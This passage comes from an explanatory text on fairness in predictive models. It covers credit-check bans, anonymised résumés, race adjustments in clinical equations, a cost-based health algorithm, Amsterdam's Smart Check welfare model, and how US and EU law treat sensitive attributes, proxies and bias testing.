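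The bans seem to have helped the people they were most directly meant for. In *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021) found that the bans raised the job-finding rate by about 28% among unemployed people who had recently had trouble meeting their expenses, and that those who found work kept it for longer. This is compatible with Bartik and Nelson's result if Black job-seekers with reasonable credit lost more than those in financial distress gained. A policymaker who wants to help people in debt could therefore favor a ban that one who wants to narrow the racial gap would oppose.

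### Names on résumés in France

Ban-the-box laws hide an applicant's criminal record but not their name, whereas a French experiment hid the name. The public employment service offered to anonymise résumés for firms that were hiring. In *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon randomly chose which of the firms that accepted would receive résumés without names and which would receive them with names. Human recruiters made the decisions.

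Firms randomly assigned to receive anonymous résumés became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. Because the assignment was random, differences between the two sets of firms are unlikely to explain the result, so the evidence that anonymity hurt minority candidates at these firms is stronger than the evidence on either kind of ban.

Behaghel and colleagues give two reasons. First, firms chose whether to take part, and those that did may have been unusually well disposed towards minority candidates. Hiding the names would then have stopped them from favouring those candidates. Second, recruiters give less weight to bad signals when they know that a candidate belongs to a minority. For example, a recruiter might excuse a long spell of unemployment if the name suggests that discrimination could have caused it. Without the name, the same gap counts fully against the candidate.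 Mayson's argument about arrests has the same structure, as does the linear model when γ is negative.

The first reason limits how far the result applies to a compulsory scheme, which would also cover firms that discriminate against minority names. Removing names might help a great deal at those firms, and a voluntary trial can't show whether it would. The second reason would apply under a compulsory scheme too, at least wherever recruiters make such allowances. Agan and Starr suggest hiding names and addresses along with criminal records, but they call the likely effect an open question, and the French result is a reason to test the idea before requiring it.

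### Race in clinical equations

Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, in a patient's blood to estimate how well the kidneys work. An equation uses this level and the patient's age and sex to estimate the kidneys' filtration rate, which is lower when they work less well. From 2009, the standard American equation multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine at the same measured kidney function. In 2021 a task force of kidney specialists recommended an equation without race.

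The multiplier could delay a transplant. In the United States, patients can start accumulating waiting time once their estimated rate falls to 20. A Black patient whose result would have been 18 without the multiplier got 21 with it and couldn't start accumulating time until the disease worsened.

Inker, Eneanya and colleagues developed the new equation in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021) and compared the estimates with direct measurements of kidney function. The table gives the median errors.

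| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 equation, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 equation, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the multiplier puts the whole error on Black patients. Refitting the equation divides the error between the groups, as the linear model would predict. The refitted 2021 equation was therefore about as inaccurate for Black patients as the one it replaced, though its estimates were too low instead of too high, and it was less accurate for everyone else. Using it leads doctors to diagnose kidney disease in more Black people, and in about the same number of other people or fewer. Supporters can reasonably prefer estimates that are too low for Black patients, since an estimate that is too high delays treatment. But a low estimate can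 also do harm, because it can lead a doctor to reduce the dose of a drug or turn down a would-be kidney donor.

Adding a feature worked better than removing one. When Inker and colleagues added cystatin C, another substance in the blood, to the race-free equation, the equation became more accurate and the difference in error between the groups shrank.

The American transplant network banned race-based estimates of kidney function in 2022. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to identify Black patients whose waiting time had started late because of the old equation and to credit them with the lost time. By March 2024, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing, hospitals had changed the waiting times of more than 14,300 people, by an average of two years. Other candidates will have moved down the list. Much of the gain came from this correction rather than from the new equation,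 and hospitals could make the correction only because they had recorded their patients' race.

Removing race from the equations that assess lung function can both help and harm Black people. *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao et al., 2024) projected that race-neutral equations would rate more Black people's lungs as impaired. As a result, Black veterans could receive over $1 billion more a year in disability payments, but some Black workers would no longer qualify for jobs that require healthy lungs, such as firefighting.

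#### A cancer model with and without race

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor and colleagues, 2023) compared models that predicted whether colorectal cancer would return in 4,230 patients after surgery. No doctor acted on the predictions, so the study shows how removing race would change the model but not how it would affect patients.

Without race, Khor and colleagues' model missed 12.0% of recurrences among Hispanic patients and 3.1% among white patients. With race, it missed 9.2% and 7.9%. Including race cut the difference between the groups from 8.9 points to 1.3, and the researchers conclude that leaving it out can make a model less fair. But most of the reduction came from missing more recurrences among white patients. The estimates are also imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the 12.0% figure is 6.0% to 18.6%), so the 2.8-point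 improvement for Hispanic patients could well be chance.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

American hospitals use software to find patients who would benefit from extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined one widely used product at a large hospital, with records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm scored every patient without using race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% for extra help, and doctors considered others with fairly high scores.

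At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Giving equally sick patients equal priority would have raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 18% to 47%.

The cause was the label, because the developer had trained the algorithm to predict what a patient would cost as a substitute for how much care the patient needed. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The score was roughly calibrated for both groups as a forecast of cost.

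Choosing different features could not have solved this without making the cost predictions less accurate. A perfect prediction of cost would still have ranked Black patients below equally sick white ones. Adding race would not have helped either, since the score was already roughly accurate on cost. Obermeyer and colleagues instead trained new models on the same features with different labels. The highest-risk group was 14% Black when the label was cost and 27% Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Unlike the labels that researchers flipped at random in experiments, the cost labels were accurate, but cost was the wrong thing to measure.

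How much harm followed is open to dispute. The manufacturer replied that predicted cost was only one of several pieces of information meant to guide hospitals. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses. That error, however, would make the study understate the disparity.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019 Amsterdam began developing Smart Check, an algorithm to select welfare applications for investigation. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

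The algorithm's only role was to flag applicants. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch register of algorithms, explains that one official then checked whether the case deserved investigation, another investigated, and a third made the final decision. But a flag alone could lead to demands for bank statements or a visit to the applicant's home.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first version of the algorithm, which the city tested without consequences for applicants.

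| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 26% | 44% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

The model did not use nationality, yet the shares of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants it flagged differed by 18 points. These rates imply that officials had labelled about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones as worth investigating, so even a model that copied the labels perfectly would have had a 13-point gap. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, so label bias could explain the gap, but so could a real difference in errors on application forms.

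The city also checked its caseworkers' decisions for bias, which few organisations do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

To fix the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases worth investigating counted for less if the applicant's nationality was non-Western and for more if it was Western, while the reverse applied to cases not worth investigating. The city thus used nationality to train the model, even though nationality was not one of the model's inputs. In tests, the reweighting nearly eliminated the difference in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not examined.

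The city then tested the model in a live pilot in 2023, with nearly 1,600 applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding cases that deserved attention. The city stopped the project that November, after spending about €500,000 on development.

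Part of the failure came from the threshold. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so a threshold suited to the training data would flag far too many. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have fixed this, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The mix of applicants or the investigators' judgement may have changed since the training cases, and the reweighting may have overcorrected.

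Chance may also explain at least the difference between the sexes. Suppose half the applicants were men and half were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher among women would be a difference of about 3 percentage points, and chance alone would typically shift that difference by about 2 points. The data are also in doubt, because the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it reran the analysis for Lighthouse Reports.

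Nobody tested a version of Smart Check that included nationality, so it is unknown whether leaving it out made the gap smaller or larger. The project's manager wanted another year or so to improve the model. A data scientist who had worked on it pointed out that stopping was also a choice, since the city returned to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected.

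## What the law forbids, requires and permits

Amsterdam left nationality out of its welfare model's inputs but used it to reweight the training data. The law treats these as different acts, so a developer needs to know whether a classifier may take a sensitive attribute as an input, whether the developer may use the attribute solely to test for bias and correct it, and whether excluding the attribute from the inputs is a defence when the classifier's decisions still disadvantage one group. American and European law mostly agree on the first question in hiring and lending, but since 2025 they have diverged on the other two.

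### The attribute as an input

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) covers lending. Both ban disparate treatment by race, colour, religion, national origin and sex. ECOA adds marital status, age and income from public assistance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau writes the main regulation under ECOA, Regulation B. Its latest rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), confirms that directly considering one of these characteristics when evaluating an application would typically be disparate treatment.

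An employer can violate Title VII even when it relies on an accurate statistic about a group. Los Angeles once made its female employees pay about 15% more into a pension fund than men, because women live longer on average. In *Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII. The statistics were correct, but Title VII protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man.

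ECOA makes an exception for age, which a statistically sound credit-scoring system may use as long as it doesn't count old age against an applicant. Outside credit, most American states let car insurers use sex, and in 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted gender as an input to COMPAS because it made the predictions more accurate.

The equivalent of disparate treatment in European Union law is direct discrimination, which can rarely be justified. Insurance used to be an exception. A 2004 directive banned premiums that depend on sex, but let member states keep them where accurate data showed a real difference in risk. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged the exemption, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down with effect from December 2012. The court reasoned that an exemption with no end date contradicted the directive's aim of equal treatment.

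Under the European Commission's guidelines on the judgment, an insurer may still use a feature that is correlated with sex if it is a risk factor in its own right. The guidelines give the example of engine size, which is correlated with sex because men tend to drive more powerful cars. A first name would presumably fail this test, since it predicts accidents mainly as a proxy for sex.

### Leaving the attribute out as a defence

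Unawareness is a good answer to a claim of disparate treatment, unless someone chose the remaining features as deliberate stand-ins. It does not answer a claim of disparate impact. The Supreme Court first recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), about a company that required a high-school diploma for jobs that didn't need one. Congress wrote the idea into Title VII in 1991. A case has three steps:

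1. The worker shows that a hiring practice disadvantages one group much more than another.
2. The employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary to the business.
3. Even then, the worker can win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer's purpose with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

For a classifier, the less discriminatory alternative can be another set of features. In the earlier invented example, adding income instead of the postcode halved the equal opportunity gap but lowered the AUC from 0.78 to 0.76. Until 2026, Regulation B applied a similar test to credit, based on whether less disparate means could reasonably serve the lender's need "as well". The regulation did not specify whether a model with an AUC of 0.76 would serve that need as well as one with an AUC of 0.78.

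*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies should have a duty to search for less discriminatory alternatives, because many different models usually predict about equally well. That seems right where the company has enough data to avoid choosing a feature set that looks fair only by chance.

#### The 2025 order and the change to Regulation B

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability. It directs all federal agencies to give enforcement of this liability low priority and to review pending cases and court settlements that rely on it, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). It also directs the attorney general to determine whether federal authority overrides state laws on the subject, according to the National Association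 of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. Because an executive order cannot repeal a statute, workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, although they can expect less help from the government.

Credit law has changed more. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, but adopted the proposal unchanged. It published the final rule on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Regulation B now states that ECOA doesn't provide for an "effects test". Consumer advocates objected strongly, including the NCLC in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

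The CFPB's main argument is that ECOA lacks wording found in other anti-discrimination laws. Title VII prohibits practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers, and the Fair Housing Act prohibits making a home "otherwise unavailable" because of race. Opponents replied that, according to a 1976 Senate report, courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices, with *Griggs* as a guide. They also pointed out that the Supreme Court has read one section of the Fair Housing Act as covering disparate impact even though it contains no such phrase. The CFPB responds that neighbouring provisions explain that reading, and that ECOA has no similar provisions.

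The textual argument is serious, but Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's new reading. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB acknowledges that two federal appeals courts accepted them, though the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds, and that two more assumed such claims were possible.

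The new rule still bans lenders from using neutral criteria as proxies if somebody designed or applied them with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people by a protected characteristic. This covers the old practice of redlining but fits trained classifiers badly. A program can give weight to a postcode because it predicts the label, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Many commenters made this objection about AI models. The CFPB replied that the result follows from the words Congress chose, and added that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and so limit access to credit. It had little evidence of the size of that burden. GAO, the audit office of Congress, notes that the CFPB expected the rule to reduce compliance costs but lacked the data to quantify this.

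The lender that used the postcode approved 80% of group A but 20% of group B. If it makes car loans, the CFPB now objects only if it can show that the lender intended to discriminate. If it makes mortgages, the Fair Housing Act also applies, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that this Act covers disparate impact, so the lender would have to justify using the postcode.

#### State rules on proxies

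Some states ask more of companies than the federal government does. A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or algorithms built on them, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and other characteristics, and requires them to check for such discrimination. New York's financial regulator said in 2024 guidance that it expects insurers to show that outside data don't serve as a proxy for a protected group. If the data have a disproportionate effect, the insurer should look for a less discriminatory variable or method.

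States also enforce general discrimination law against lenders. In 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its model for disparate impact, and that one feature, the average default rate at an applicant's college, had penalised Black and Hispanic applicants.

#### Indirect discrimination in Europe

In the EU, leaving out the protected attribute is not a defence to indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. To decide whether the means are necessary, courts consider whether less discriminatory alternatives exist, much as American courts do in the third step of a disparate impact case.

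Using a feature that looks neutral can be direct discrimination. The Court of Justice held in 1990 that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be pregnant. An employer that removed sex from a classifier but kept pregnancy could therefore still discriminate directly. In the *CHEZ* case of 2015, a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, too high for customers to read. The court said this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted because of the residents' ethnicity, and would otherwise need justification. The complainant kept a shop in the district but was not Roma herself, so a member of group A living in the south of the lender's city might likewise be able to object to the use of postcodes.

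EU directives ban discrimination by race in both work and services, but their rules on age, religion and disability cover only work. Whether a lender may use age therefore depends largely on national law.

### Using the attribute to test and correct

Testing a classifier for discrimination requires data on group membership. In the United States, federal law requires mortgage lenders to record applicants' race and sex, but Regulation B stops most other lenders from asking, except for a self-test. Many lenders estimate race from surnames and addresses instead. During the 2026 rulemaking, some companies asked the CFPB to confirm that they could continue. It declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. The practice isn't banned, but lenders have no explicit assurance that it is legally safe.

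Outsiders will also have less data to test with. A separate rule of May 2026 removed loan prices and reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report on small-business credit, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page.

Correcting a disparity carries more legal risk than testing for one. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because almost no Black candidates would have been promoted. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the candidates who had passed, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. The court added that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. This seems to allow choosing features with group gaps in mind, provided the choice is made before any decisions are.

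The law leaves much less room for group thresholds. Since 1991 Title VII has expressly forbidden employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests by race or sex, and a classifier that scores job applicants may well count as such a test. Lenders could once use special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but the new Regulation B bars for-profit lenders from defining those programmes by race, colour, national origin or sex.

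#### Article 4a of the AI Act

European data protection law generally prohibits processing "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and nationality are not on the list, so a developer can use them for testing under the ordinary rules.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems, including those for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, to examine their datasets for bias and take corrective measures (van Bekkum 2024, *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*). Article 10(5) created an exception that let these providers process special categories of data for that purpose. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a.

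Under Article 4a, a provider may process special categories only as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and under these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits re-use, protects the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, and controls and documents access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
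- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first.
- The provider records why it needed the data.

The new article extends the permission to companies and authorities that merely use a high-risk system. It also covers other AI systems where bias could lead to unlawful discrimination or similar harm. The EU's data protection bodies had asked in January 2026 for the scope to stay narrow, according to the National Law Review.

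The same regulation postponed the duties on high-risk systems. Those for systems used in hiring, credit and benefits now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. A European bank may process ethnicity to check its credit model for bias, but the AI Act won't require this check until December 2027.

Article 4a suits a model that uses the attribute in training but not in its decisions, as Žliobaitė proposed. It is less suited to group thresholds, which require everyone's ethnicity at the moment of decision for as long as the system runs. That is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete the data. Group thresholds also raise problems under discrimination law. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that could give a university post to a sufficiently qualified woman ahead of a better-qualified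 man.

### The dispute over inputs

The legal scholar Talia Gillis argues in *The Input Fallacy* (2022) that fair-lending law wrongly focuses on a model's inputs. Gillis simulated credit pricing on mortgage data and found that excluding race, or race and its proxies, did not reliably prevent disparities, while including race could reduce them. Limiting lenders to a list of approved inputs did no better. Gillis proposes that regulators instead test the prices a model produces. The experiments on dropping features largely support the criticism of input restrictions. Testing prices would require more work from regulators, who would have to choose a measure of disparity and obtain data on race, and the CFPB has since moved in the opposite direction.

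In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz count the use of a neutral feature as proxy discrimination only when the feature is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because it reveals a protected characteristic. They argue that predictive models will discriminate in this way by default whenever the characteristic helps to predict the outcome and no available feature more directly captures why it does. In the linear model, the proxy effect is the extra weight that X takes on when the developer drops S and γ is not zero. If they are right, a test that depends on intention will miss most cases. The remedies they consider include lists of approved variables and statistical methods that remove the proxy effect, but Gillis thinks both are inadequate.

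*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* proposes that, under European law, a proxy can amount to direct discrimination only if the feature can stand in for the protected characteristic and the model actually uses it that way. Proxy strength measures something close to the first condition, and a test such as the Equal Treatment Inspector provides evidence about the second.

American lawyers disagree about whether a developer may take race into account to reduce a gap between racial groups. The CFPB fears that the threat of disparate-impact claims pushes lenders into racial balancing, which it thinks may be unconstitutional. It quotes Justice Scalia's remark in *Ricci* that disparate-impact rules "place a racial thumb on the scales". Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that many ways of using race in design are not racial preferences. She distinguishes *Ricci* because the New Haven firefighters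 had already passed an exam, whereas nobody has a right to be judged by a particular model before it exists. Her argument is persuasive when a developer compares feature sets and then applies one model to everybody, but much weaker when the developer sets different thresholds for different groups.

### The five positions under each system

| Position | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
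| Leave out the sensitive attribute | Easy; close to a full defence under the new Regulation B, but not under Title VII or the Fair Housing Act | Easy, and usually required; no defence to indirect discrimination |
| Remove proxies as well | Probably lawful before deployment; hard to test where lenders can't ask about race | Lawful; Article 4a allows testing on ethnicity under strict conditions |
| Choose features by causal role | Lawful in principle; a list of admissible features could help show business necessity | Lawful in principle; the list could help show objective justification |
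| Choose by fairness scores or public judgement | Scores suit the search for alternatives; public approval is no defence | Scores can help show necessity; public approval is no defence |
| Keep every feature and correct elsewhere | Hard; the attribute as input and group thresholds are both mostly unlawful | Hard at the point of decision; easier if the correction happens in training |

The last row is a problem for people who favour accurate prediction, because group thresholds are the correction they have most reason to want. The obvious substitute may also be unlawful. It is a fairness constraint that uses the attribute only in training, like the one that favoured long-haired job applicants. A lender using a similar constraint would not look at an applicant's sex when deciding on a loan, but the new Regulation B also covers neutral criteria that someone designs as proxies with the intention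 of advantaging a group.
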